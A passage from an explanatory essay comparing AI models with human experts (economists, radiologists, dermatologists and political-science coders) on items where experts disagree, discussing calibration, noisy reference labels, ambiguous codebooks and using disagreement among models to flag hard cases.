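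The amount of disagreement measured also depends on the scale. Gordon and Dahl merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and counted "no opinion" as "uncertain". Only 30% of responses then differed from the most common one, and 6% took the opposite side. Gürdal and Torul's five-point scale makes economists look more divided, partly because it treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers.

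Gordon and Dahl found no sign of liberal and conservative camps on a panel of 41 economists. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects that a hand-picked panel can't represent the profession, and cites a wider survey in which economics professors who voted Democratic often answered differently from those who voted Republican. Differing standards may therefore matter more among economists in general than on this panel. Every model in Gürdal and Torul's study did worse on propositions about what governments should do than on factual ones, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. This might reflect differing values, but checking that would require economists' own match rates on both kinds of proposition.

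The Clark Center tries to prevent ambiguity by sending panellists draft questions and asking for corrections. Since September 2022, it has also used only two words to describe the size of effects, "substantial" and "measurable". An effect is substantial if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question. Two economists with identical estimates of an effect could still disagree about whether it is substantial.

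The models were given less information than the economists, as the prompt that Gürdal and Torul quote includes neither these definitions nor the date of the poll. One early statement predicted that the Federal Reserve's new policies of 2011 would raise growth by at least 1% in 2012. The economists voted in advance, while the models had learned from text written long afterwards. When the Clark Center later asked its original panellists whether they would now vote differently on past statements, several said yes, but the center left its charts of the original votes unchanged. A model that reflects later evidence can therefore lose marks for giving the answer that the economists would give today.

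### Questions from after a model's training

Gürdal and Torul attribute the models' errors on contested propositions to thin or conflicting training data. They did not measure how much text on each topic the training data contained, but they ran one test of the effect of missing knowledge. A model's training data ends at a cutoff date. If the model's accuracy depends on that data covering a question, its error should jump for polls published just after the cutoff.

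They applied this test to two older models, because too few polls came after the newer models' cutoffs, and used polls from a year and a half on either side of each cutoff. The error of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro jumped by 0.213 steps (p = 0.028), or about one extra one-step miss for every five propositions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku showed no detectable jump (−0.053 steps, p = 0.664).

Gürdal and Torul suggest that Gemini relied on memory while Claude generalized. They acknowledge that failing to detect a jump does not prove that a model generalizes. The contrast between the two models is also uncertain. The p-values imply that the two jumps differ by only about 1.7 standard errors if the estimates are independent, which is short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the polls were spread evenly over time, each side of a cutoff would contain only about 90 propositions.

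The cause of the jump at Gemini's cutoff is also unclear. The center publishes its votes and comments, so Gemini may have been trained on the panel's answers to older polls. The jump could reflect the lack of such answers for newer polls rather than a gap in its knowledge of economics. Propositions published after the cutoff may also happen to be more contested. Gürdal and Torul think this is unlikely to explain the jump, because the time trend vanished in their regression, but that regression covers all 14 years and is weak evidence about the months around the cutoff.

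Even if the jump reflects missing knowledge, economists' disagreement would be a poor way to detect it, because panellists keep up with the news after a model's training ends. They may agree about an event too recent to be in its training data.

### Stated confidence

A model could make up for its errors on contested questions by reporting less confidence. Gürdal and Torul tested this by relating each model's confidence to the standard deviation of the economists' votes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell most, by about 2.5 points out of 10 for each one-step increase in the standard deviation, or 1.25 points for a more typical half step. Grok 4.1's confidence averaged 8.4 and fell by only 0.7 points per step, so a high rating from it is only weak evidence that economists agree.

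They also tested whether a model's confidence predicted when it would match the modal vote. In the most settled third of propositions, it was of little use for most models, and for some it pointed slightly the wrong way. In the most contested third, the models differed widely:

| Model | Rise in the chance of a match per extra point of confidence, contested third |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 16.5 percentage points |
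| GPT-4o | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.3 |

Models match the modal vote less often on contested propositions, but their confidence falls only modestly, so the gap between the two widens. In some groups of related propositions, especially in finance and macroeconomics, match rates drop sharply while confidence stays high. Gürdal and Torul call this section of their results a "calibration collapse", although for the first three models confidence is *more* informative on contested propositions.

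Calling this overconfidence assumes that a rating of 8 out of 10 means an 80% chance of matching the most common vote, but the prompt asked for confidence in the answer itself. Economists also use the scale in different ways. In the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* poll, Costas Meghir of Yale voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, presumably because he was sure the evidence was ambiguous. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 1 and wrote that it was too early to say.

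Economists are also badly calibrated by this standard. The average gap between confidence and match rate was larger for them than for 13 of the 15 models. The most confident economists were less likely to match the modal vote than the moderately confident, perhaps because people who reject a consensus tend to feel strongly about it. Gordon and Dahl had also found that panellists who were generally more confident were more willing to oppose the consensus. If the experts' own confidence does not track agreement with the panel, the same mismatch in a model is not clear evidence that it understands economics poorly.

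### Scoring models against findings instead of votes

Gürdal and Torul's models are dated, and nobody seems to have published a later comparison of models with this panel. By October 2026, Irwin (2026) was reporting in *AI economic research is getting really good* that AI tools had become "shockingly good" at much of the work economists produce.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, avoided the unstable modal vote by asking 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. To find contested items, they had four models state which result a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 of 10,490 findings. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications and accepted nearly all.

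The proprietary models were right on 60.8% of the contested findings and 74.5% of the others. The models with publicly available weights scored 51.7% and 63.8%. No panel's votes determined the right answers or which findings counted as contested, so noise in a modal vote can't explain these gaps. This makes them better evidence than Gürdal and Torul's regression that models are less accurate on contested economic questions.

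This comparison relies on language models' judgments of ideological dispute, not on measured disagreement among economists, and journals may favour certain kinds of results. Much of the gap seems to come from findings that neither side expected. Going by the reported figures, the proprietary models scored about 69% on the 878 contested findings that fitted one side's expectation, but only about 21% on the other 178. Unexpected results presumably lower scores on uncontested topics too, so a fair comparison would have to separate them out there as well.

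Lee and colleagues also found that 17 of the 20 models did better when the published result was the one supporters of intervention would expect. The average advantage was 8.5 percentage points for the proprietary models and 14.2 for the others, and the overall pattern held after they matched findings by estimated difficulty. The spread of economists' votes might suggest where such a lean could cause errors, but it would not show which way a model leans.

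There is little evidence on how economists would do on the same test. *EconCausal* (2025), the benchmark Lee and colleagues built on, tested three economists on ten questions each per task. The economists scored 35.6% on the economics questions in the first task, compared with 55.8% for the proprietary models. On the second task, the economists scored 70.0% and the models 68.9%. The sample is far too small to show whether the models' advantage over economists shrinks or grows on contested findings.

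## Radiologists reading chest X-rays and mammograms

Elangovan and colleagues compared four language models with three outside radiologists on the same 500 chest X-rays, taken from a Stanford collection called CheXpert. The study of economists had no such comparison with outside experts. Five other radiologists had marked each X-ray for findings such as an enlarged heart, and their majority answer was the reference for judging both the models and the outside radiologists. The models were multimodal (they accept pictures as well as text), and each was shown the images and asked whether the patient had each condition. They were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

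For each finding, Elangovan and colleagues sorted the images by whether the five radiologists had all agreed, split four to one, or split three to two. On average, the outside radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time on unanimous images and 63% on three-to-two images. The binomial model predicts 60% for three-to-two images, so the drop mostly reflects how easily such a narrow majority could have gone the other way. The models' accuracy also fell, so by raw error alone, they do worst where experts disagree.

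### Where the models fall short of radiologists

The models often did worst relative to the radiologists when the panel agreed. For example, on support devices (tubes, wires and pacemakers), the radiologists' F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 on unanimous images and 0.72 on images where the panel split three to two. The models scored about 0.76 on both, well below the radiologists on the unanimous images and slightly above them on the split ones.

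An overall average can hide this. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists' F1 was 0.68 across all 500 images and Gemini 3's was 0.66, but on the unanimous images alone, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. Elangovan and colleagues point out that earlier studies had reported expert-level performance on CheXpert because of similar averages, such as 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists.

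The table shows how much higher the radiologists scored than Gemini 3 on four findings, in hundredths. A negative number means Gemini 3 scored higher.

| Finding | Accuracy, 3–2 | Accuracy, 4–1 | Accuracy, unanimous | F1, 3–2 | F1, 4–1 | F1, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 5 | 13 | 26 | −3 | 7 | 22 |
| Enlarged heart | 3 | 7 | 7 | −3 | 2 | 35 |
| Lung opacity (a pale patch) | 3 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
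| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 7 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The average hides the gap for enlarged hearts because the overall F1 mostly reflects performance on disputed images. F1 doesn't count images correctly read as negative, so it depends heavily on the positive ones. The majority saw an enlarged heart in about 151 images, and at least one radiologist disagreed on all but six of those.

The figure of 0.35 is also fragile because it depends on those six images. The reported scores fit only one set of counts, in which Gemini 3 found four of the six enlarged hearts and raised 13 false alarms among the other 156 images. That makes 15 mistakes in all, compared with about three for each radiologist. The difference is real, but it is only seven percentage points in accuracy. A program that always answered "no" would have been more accurate than Gemini 3 on these images, even though its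 F1 would have been zero.

The evidence on support devices is much stronger. The panel was unanimous on 345 images, and Gemini 3 was wrong on 28% of them, compared with 2% for the radiologists. Judging from its scores, it found nearly every device but also reported one in about half of the images where all five radiologists saw none. Looking for disagreement among radiologists would not reveal these mistakes.

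The same habit explains why Gemini 3 appeared to beat the radiologists on disputed images. Only 50 images were disputed for support devices, and Gemini's scores imply that it answered "yes" to at least 46 of them. Answering "yes" to all 50 would have produced an F1 of 0.73, above the radiologists' 0.72. The radiologists still had higher accuracy, at 67% compared with Gemini's 62%.

### How general the reversal is

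Elangovan and colleagues found that the radiologists' lead over the models was generally larger on unanimous images, across all the findings and models. But for atelectasis, their lead over Gemini 3 was larger on images where they disagreed. For enlarged hearts, GPT-5.1 trailed them by 10 points of accuracy on images where they split three to two and by 8 on unanimous ones.

Some widening of the gap is also unavoidable, because even experts don't beat a coin flipper by much on three-to-two images. One way to allow for this is to divide the model's lead over a coin flipper by the radiologists' lead. This works best for lung opacity and support devices, where about half the images are positive. On lung opacity, Gemini 3's lead was about 75% of the radiologists' lead on three-to-two images and 85% on unanimous ones, so by this measure it did slightly better where the panel agreed, even though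 the gap in points grew. On support devices, its lead was about 71% of theirs on three-to-two images and only 46% on unanimous ones.

Of these two findings, only the results for support devices suggest a weakness that is worse on clear images. Even for support devices, the figure for disputed images is uncertain, because an accuracy score on 50 images has a standard error of about seven percentage points. For some rarer findings, the three-to-two group has 12 images or fewer, and a few chance matches can raise the radiologists' score to 80%.

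Disputed images are also unreliable for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on images where the radiologists split three to two, but worse on images where they were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues trust the result from the unanimous images, which is reasonable.

### Reporting results by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend that researchers report results separately for each level of agreement whenever experts don't score highly. For each group, they recommend giving the number of items, the share of positive answers and the number of experts who judged each item. The group sizes matter because without them readers couldn't tell that the gap of 0.35 depends on six positive images. They also warn against drawing conclusions from an overall score below 80% on a yes/no task.

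Researchers should also analyze each finding separately. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists' agreement with the majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.81 for hiatal hernia to 0.48 for airspace opacity. If a study pooled all findings and sorted them by agreement, it would partly compare hernias with opacities. In *CheXthought* (2026), radiologists disagreed with each other at a rate of 31.8%, three AI models disagreed with radiologists at 32.3%, and the models disagreed with each other at 33.8%, but the rates for individual findings diverged substantially. The radiologists also read different X-rays than the models did, so the similar overall rates don't show that people and models struggle with the same images.

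Any overall score depends on how many disputed cases the test includes, and researchers can change that number by accident. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) starts with 318 cases that three dermatologists all considered gradable. It keeps only the 78 for which the researchers could work out each dermatologist's answer from the published labels. Those 78 had lower confidence and weaker consensus than the 240 excluded cases. If the pattern for support devices holds for skin, this selection would make models look closer to dermatologists than they are.

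High agreement can also come from giving people an easier task. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels people assigned from X-rays with labels they assigned from written reports. People who read the reports agreed closely (kappa of 0.80 to 0.94), while agreement on the images depended heavily on how the researchers treated "uncertain" answers. Two people can agree about what a report says even if the radiologist who wrote it misread the image.

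Elangovan and colleagues regard high scores on high-agreement items as the best evidence of a model's ability. That makes sense for ranking models, but a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion on a disputed image. Researchers need a better standard than a three-to-two vote among radiologists to judge whether a model's opinion on such an image is any good.

### Mammograms from German screening

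Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed about 200,000 mammograms from a study by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Elangovan and colleagues used the mammograms that radiologists had read without AI. As the reference, they took the two radiologists' shared answer, or the consensus decision from the discussion if the two had disagreed.

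The AI system's accuracy was 42 percentage points below the human figure where the readers agreed and 25 points below where they split. No outside doctor had read the mammograms, so the human figure is simulated, and what looks like the reversal on a much larger scale may not be real. Elangovan and colleagues simulated a doctor by picking at random from the labels behind the reference answer, repeating this five times and averaging the scores. The simulated doctor scored 100% where the readers agreed, because every label matched the reference, and 67% where they split, because two of the three labels matched. These scores would have been the same if the radiologists had been guessing. A real third radiologist would sometimes contradict two who agree, as the outside radiologists did on 5% of the unanimous chest X-ray readings, so the simulation exaggerates the gap on agreed mammograms.

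The AI's score is also misleading. The system, made by the German company Vara, is an image classifier, not a language model. It tags a mammogram "normal" only when it rates the image as highly unsuspicious, and it left 47% of these mammograms untagged. Counting every untagged mammogram as "suspicious" gives an accuracy of 56% against the radiologists' recall decisions, which matches the overall figure in the reanalysis. Elangovan and colleagues therefore appear to have scored a cautious sorting tool as if it were making diagnoses. The tool sorted fairly well, tagging as normal only 25 of the 1,202 women later confirmed to have cancer. The mammograms therefore add little support for the reversal in the X-rays.

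### Whether disputed mammograms were unreadable or misread

Mammograms have an advantage over the chest X-rays because a biopsy can later show whether a suspicious area was cancer. Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013), in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, reviewed two years of cancers found by a London screening programme. In 57 of 670 cases (8.5%), one reader had flagged the mammogram and the other had not. Of these cancers, 85% were small (15 millimetres or less), but they were of the same types as the rest.

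In those 57 cases, one trained reader saw enough in the image to become suspicious, and the other missed a real cancer. But the audit covers only cancers, so it leaves out the split readings where the suspicious reader was wrong. Among the German women screened without AI, 21,996 had their images discussed at a consensus meeting because at least one reader was suspicious. Doctors recalled 7,727 of these women and found cancer in 1,202, so most of the suspicions were not confirmed. Some splits presumably arose because both readers could see the same things but one was more willing to risk a false alarm.

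The Vara system's apparent accuracy depends heavily on whether its tags are compared with radiologists' readings or with cancer diagnoses. It had tagged 5,454 of the women who went to a consensus meeting as normal, contradicting at least one radiologist each time. Only 25 of those women turned out to have cancer, though that number could rise because few of them had a biopsy and some cancers appear later.

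Other cases show that radiologists can miss a cancer they are able to recognize. The Vara system prompted radiologists to look again at 2,233 mammograms they had read as unsuspicious. They changed their minds about 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second reader might have caught some.

Two readers can agree that a mammogram is normal and both be wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. It also flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a woman has been given a normal result. It raised false alarms for only 5.7% of women without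 cancer, so chance can't explain most of those detections. All of the interval cancers it flagged would have counted as the system's mistakes if it had been graded against the radiologists' original decisions.

### Skin conditions with uncertain answers

Dermatology provides a second example of the reversal, with real outside experts. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) compared an image classifier with the Stanford dermatologists who had originally assessed the test cases. A panel of three dermatologists supplied the reference diagnosis for each case. An answer counted as correct if its first three suggestions included the panel's leading diagnosis.

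| Panel's agreement, photos taken in clinics | Classifier | Stanford dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 82% | 92% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% |

The classifier's raw error doubled from the first row to the last, while its excess error fell from ten points to slightly below zero. On photos patients had taken themselves, it scored 72% when the panel was unanimous, while the dermatologist scored more than 90%. One cause was that Stanford's patients had a different mix of conditions from the classifier's training data. When Rikhye and colleagues selected test cases to match the training mix, the classifier's accuracy on the clinic photos rose by 10 points. Dermatologists can easily agree about a condition that is rare in a classifier's training data, so their agreement doesn't show whether the classifier has this kind of weakness.

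Choosing one reference diagnosis hides how uncertain the panel was. In the standard method, each dermatologist ranks the possible diagnoses, and a diagnosis gets 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. Suppose two dermatologists rank eczema first and psoriasis second, and a third ranks them the other way round. Eczema gets 2.5 points and psoriasis gets 2, so eczema becomes the reference diagnosis and a model that answers "psoriasis" is marked wrong.

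*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the dermatologists' rankings as evidence about the answer. Its method generates many sets of probabilities for the possible diagnoses, all compatible with the rankings, and records which diagnosis is most probable in each set. If eczema came first in 60% of the sets, a model that answered "eczema" would score 0.6 instead of 1, and one that answered "psoriasis" could score up to 0.4 instead of 0. The researchers found that the standard method severely overestimated performance on real cases. The corrected scores varied by several percentage points depending on how much the researchers trusted each dermatologist, which they could not determine from the data.

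They also distinguish uncertainty caused by individual dermatologists' mistakes from uncertainty caused by information missing from the photo. More dermatologists, or better-trained ones, can correct for the mistakes but can't recover the missing information. The corrected scores still do little to separate an expert from a guesser on cases that divide the panel evenly, so it would make sense to report them by level of agreement too.

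Biopsies can show when a photo is the cause of a wrong diagnosis. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found 823 close-up images of skin growths that all of their image classifiers got wrong. Chance would produce at most three. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that all the classifiers got right. They were correct on 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. They also agreed with one another less on the difficult images (Fleiss' kappa of 0.275, compared with 0.456).

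Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 difficult images, and a tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels. Most of these growths therefore had a known diagnosis that neither the classifiers nor the dermatologists could reliably get from the picture. This was partly due to poor image quality, as the dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because they were blurred or otherwise inadequate. But the dermatologists agreed only moderately even on the easier images, so treating their disagreement as a sign of likely error would also have flagged many images that the classifiers got right.

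Even pathologists examining skin tissue under a microscope agree only moderately, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), so some diagnoses "confirmed" by tissue examination might have been different with another pathologist.

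## Political scientists coding texts

No test can show whether a speech in parliament is "emotive", whereas a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right. Political scientists who need such labels usually write a codebook, a set of definitions and rules, and have human coders apply it to each text. They then judge any model that does the same job against the coders' labels.

Nakamura and colleagues chose one yes/no category from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study. They gave the human coders and the models the same codebooks. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, coded all 1,400 texts without discussing them. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026), coded the same texts. The researchers also paid 165 crowd workers to code 20 texts each.

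The three coders disagreed on only 2 of 100 texts when they looked for negative campaigning in messages from a laboratory election, but on 70 of 100 when they looked for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.87 for the first task and slightly below the chance level of zero for the second. In the seven studies where the coders' alpha was above 0.4, it averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an average alpha with the coders of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the coders' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Most models therefore agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another.

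### Agreement on individual texts

Nakamura and colleagues then held out each coder in turn. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and counted how often the models matched the held-out coder. The table also shows how often either of the other two coders matched the held-out coder, which follows from the number of texts on which all three agreed (565 of 700 in the more reliable studies and 440 of 700 in the others).

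| Match with the held-out coder | Clear texts | Ambiguous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Models, more reliable studies | 89% | 66% |
| Another coder, more reliable studies | 93% | 50% |
| Models, less reliable studies | 81% | 65% |
| Another coder, less reliable studies | 84% | 50% |

The 50% is guaranteed, because when two coders split on a yes/no label, the third must agree with exactly one of them. The models' 66% therefore doesn't show that they did better than people on ambiguous texts. A fairer comparison would be with a fourth coder. If 78% of all coders would choose the same label for a text, a fourth coder would match the third 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²). But a model that always gave the more popular label would also score 66% if 66% of coders would choose that label. The models' score could be typical of a human coder or the best possible, depending on how divided coders in general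 would be.

Rare categories make the score even harder to interpret. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the coders' labels were "yes". Suppose each coder says yes to a random tenth of the texts. When two of them disagree, the third, held-out coder will say no 90% of the time, so a program that always answered "no" would match that coder on 90% of the ambiguous texts. Alpha corrects for this, but the percentages in the table don't.

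The "clear" column also includes some texts that divided the panel, because the coder held out is sometimes the one who disagreed. Without those texts, and with the studies in each group pooled, the models matched all three coders on about 93% of unanimous texts in the more reliable studies and 90% in the others. They were about five times as likely to depart from the majority on split texts as on unanimous ones in the more reliable studies, and three and a half times as likely in the others. But there were far fewer split texts, so checking only those would miss about 45% of the models' departures in the more reliable studies and a third in the others.

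The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that split the coders. Their average Gini impurity rose from 0.075 on unanimous texts to 0.250 on split ones in the more reliable studies, and from 0.085 to 0.239 in the others. For comparison, a vote of 12 models to 1 has an impurity of 0.14, and a vote of 11 to 2 has 0.26. Noise in the reference labels can't explain this result, because it doesn't depend on whose label counts as correct.

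### Comparing the models with specialists

Nakamura and colleagues recruited additional coders for two of the studies. Two specialists coded speeches for whether they treated climate change as a security threat, and three coded World Bank loan conditions for whether they concerned fiscal policy. Each specialist coded the 10 texts in their study that the models had agreed on most and the 10 that the models had agreed on least.

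| Rate of agreement | Texts where models agreed most | Texts where models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Model with coder | 96% | 58% |
| Specialist with coder | 90% | 56% |
| Coder with coder | 93% | 60% |
| Specialist with specialist | 93% | 60% |

Measured against the coders, the models' raw error rose from 4% on the uncontested texts to 42% on the contested ones. The specialists' error rose almost as much, so the models' excess error stayed slightly below zero, at about −6 percentage points on the uncontested texts and −3 on the contested ones. These figures are rough because they come from only 40 texts, but they are the study's best evidence that models have no more trouble with contested texts than experts do.

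### Unclear texts and hard texts

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the texts or codebooks causes much of the disagreement. But people and models would also struggle with the same texts if right answers existed but were hard to find.

The annotators disagreed, for example, about a World Bank loan condition under which a government had halved its registration fees for new businesses and property sales. The codebook defined fiscal policy as covering taxes, spending and debt. In French-speaking countries such fees are usually a form of tax, so a coder who knew this would have good reason to label the condition as fiscal policy. The annotators also disagreed about a speech praising a colleague's "distinguished record" of campaigning for local hospitals. No extra fact would settle whether ordinary parliamentary courtesy counts as emotive rhetoric.

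The codebooks probably created some of the ambiguity. Most of the original studies had not published theirs, so Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft new ones from the articles, limiting each definition and rule to 10 words. They then checked the drafts. The climate codebook listed threats to a country's existence as a borderline case if the speaker didn't mention security, but included no instructions for coding them.

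The pattern didn't disappear when Nakamura and colleagues repeated the exercise on three other studies, which had better codebooks with detailed instructions. When the task was to find nostalgia in party manifestos, the models' average impurity was 0.16 on texts where the original four coders agreed and 0.30 where they didn't. In a study of British manifestos with six original coders, impurity rose from 0.28 to 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

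Other evidence counts against some kinds of difficulty as the cause of disagreement. The specialists agreed with one another no more often than the students did, so a lack of background knowledge probably wasn't the main problem in those two studies. If the texts were simply hard to read, we would also expect more disagreement on those with rare words, garbled sentences or unclear pronouns. Nakamura and colleagues tested six such features. Only length clearly predicted disagreement among the coders, and none clearly predicted disagreement among the models.

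### Rewriting the instructions

A stronger test is to change the instructions while keeping the texts the same. If coders disagree because the codebook allows several readings, specifying one should make them agree more often. It shouldn't help much if they disagree because they lack facts about the world.

Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for a study of advice to American presidents during Cold War crises. Coders had to decide whether each document was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters, and many documents discussed both. The new codebook explained how to treat these documents and gave examples, including a memo about attacking bases in Cambodia (military) and one about opposition to the Shah of Iran (political). As mentioned earlier, the rewrite raised the coders' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64 and brought most of the recent models closer to them.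 Several models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders, but two small ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

Familiarity with the texts may explain some of the coders' gain, but not the models', since a model's earlier answers don't affect its later ones. Still, part of the models' gain could come from the coders' labels becoming more consistent and so easier to match.

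The crowd workers provide a cleaner comparison. Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned 10 workers to the old codebook and 12 to the new one, and both groups coded the same 20 texts. Average impurity fell from 0.42 with the old codebook to 0.29 with the new one. Because the workers had no earlier experience of the texts, this drop supports the view that the old instructions were part of the problem. But the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.005 implies, because the significance test treats the 20 texts as independent even though the same few workers coded all of them. The workers' agreement with the three coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance.

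Coders can also agree more often without their labels becoming more meaningful, for example if they count every unclear text as "no". The three coders don't seem to have simply settled on a convention of their own, because under the new codebook they disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with one another.

This was one codebook, which Nakamura and colleagues considered underspecified from the start, so it can't show how much of the disagreement in the other 13 studies would disappear with better instructions. To find out, researchers would need to rewrite several codebooks, use coders who hadn't written them, and have a control group code the texts twice under the old rules. There is some similar evidence from linguistics, where *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) links low agreement about evaluative language to guidelines that didn't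 specify whether annotators should mark implied evaluations as well as explicit ones.

### Using models in place of a panel

Most researchers can't afford to have several people code thousands of texts. Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose having several models code every text and people review those on which the models disagree most, because these texts would probably divide people too. The crowd workers' labels support this, with an average impurity of 0.24 on the texts where the models agreed most and 0.38 on those where they agreed least.

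Running one model repeatedly is cheaper but less dependable. Nakamura and colleagues ran each of seven models ten times with some randomness in its answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts the coders disagreed on and 11% of the others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was about 2% for both groups. A model that is confidently wrong will keep giving the same answer, which is why *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) recommends checking it against a different model.

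But different models can also be confidently wrong on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all missed 6 of 46 difficult science questions. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes.

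Models can also agree where people don't. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, compared models with people on ten tasks. Across the tasks, the more the three best models agreed with one another, the more they tended to agree with people (a correlation of 0.65). But agreement among models can still be a poor guide to agreement among people, as two of the tasks show:

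| Task | Alpha among people | Alpha among models |
|---|---|---|
| Is this summary of a piece of code concise? | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Did this change to a program fix the problem a warning described? | 0.80 | 0.12 |

On the first task, a researcher who looked only at the models would not notice that programmers disagree. On the second, the researcher might blame the instructions when the problem was that the models couldn't do the task. These models were from 2024. Newer, more capable ones may well handle the second task, but they still might not disagree about conciseness as people do.

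Nakamura and colleagues partly guard against both problems. They advise researchers to have human coders code a small random sample first and to drop any model that agrees with the coders much less than they agree with one another.

### Bounds for texts without a settled label

Some texts will remain ambiguous even with a good codebook. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that errors in labels, random or systematic, can bias any later analysis. The usual corrections treat human labels as the truth, which doesn't help if a text has no single correct label. Nakamura and colleagues instead calculate the result under the most extreme ways of labelling the ambiguous texts.

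Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 speeches treat climate change as a security threat. The models disagree strongly on 100 speeches, and 260 of the other 900 are labelled "yes". The lower bound on the share is 26%, if all 100 disputed speeches are really "no", and the upper bound is 36%, if they are all "yes".

The models may have missed some ambiguous speeches because they all gave them the same label. To correct for this, the researcher reads a random sample of 200 speeches. Suppose 8 of these are ambiguous even though the models agreed on them, with 3 labelled "yes" and 5 labelled "no". Suppose also that all the disputed speeches in the sample really are ambiguous. The lower bound then falls by 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points, because those 3 might be "no", and the upper bound rises by 5/200, or 2.5 points, because those 5 might be "yes". The corrected range is 24.5%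 to 38.5%.

Ambiguous texts can make comparisons between groups much less certain. For example, if 100 speeches from large countries include 30 clearly labeled "yes" and 10 that are ambiguous, the share of "yes" speeches is between 30% and 40%. If 100 speeches from small countries include 25 clearly labeled "yes" and 15 that are ambiguous, their share is between 25% and 40%. The share for large countries could then be anywhere from 10 points below the share for small countries to 15 points above it.

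Nakamura and colleagues reanalysed a study of climate speeches at the United Nations, which had concluded that permanent members of the Security Council were more likely than other countries to present climate change as a security issue, and that small island states were less likely to. Three coders reviewed 200 of the 4,525 passages and classified 24 as ambiguous. Two standard methods gave precise estimates, but different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

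The bounds depend on how accurately ambiguous texts are identified. One of the three coders made the final decision on every passage that raised doubts. Calling too many texts ambiguous makes the bounds wide and perhaps useless, while missing some makes them too narrow. The random sample corrects for ambiguous texts that the models missed, but not for ones that the reviewers also missed.

### Sending disputed texts to experts

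He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among models to improve a codebook for mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had spent six months developing the codebook, which had 29 labels for what a tutor might be doing, such as giving a hint or praising a student's effort, plus "none".

He and colleagues returned to the first version of the codebook and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new remarks by tutors. They then tried several ways of using the remarks the models disagreed on. In the most successful one, each expert spent about three hours labelling 60 of these remarks and explaining the labels, without seeing the models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the codebook accordingly. The six models used each version of the codebook to label 4,032 other remarks, and He and colleagues compared the models'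 combined answers with labels the experts had agreed on.

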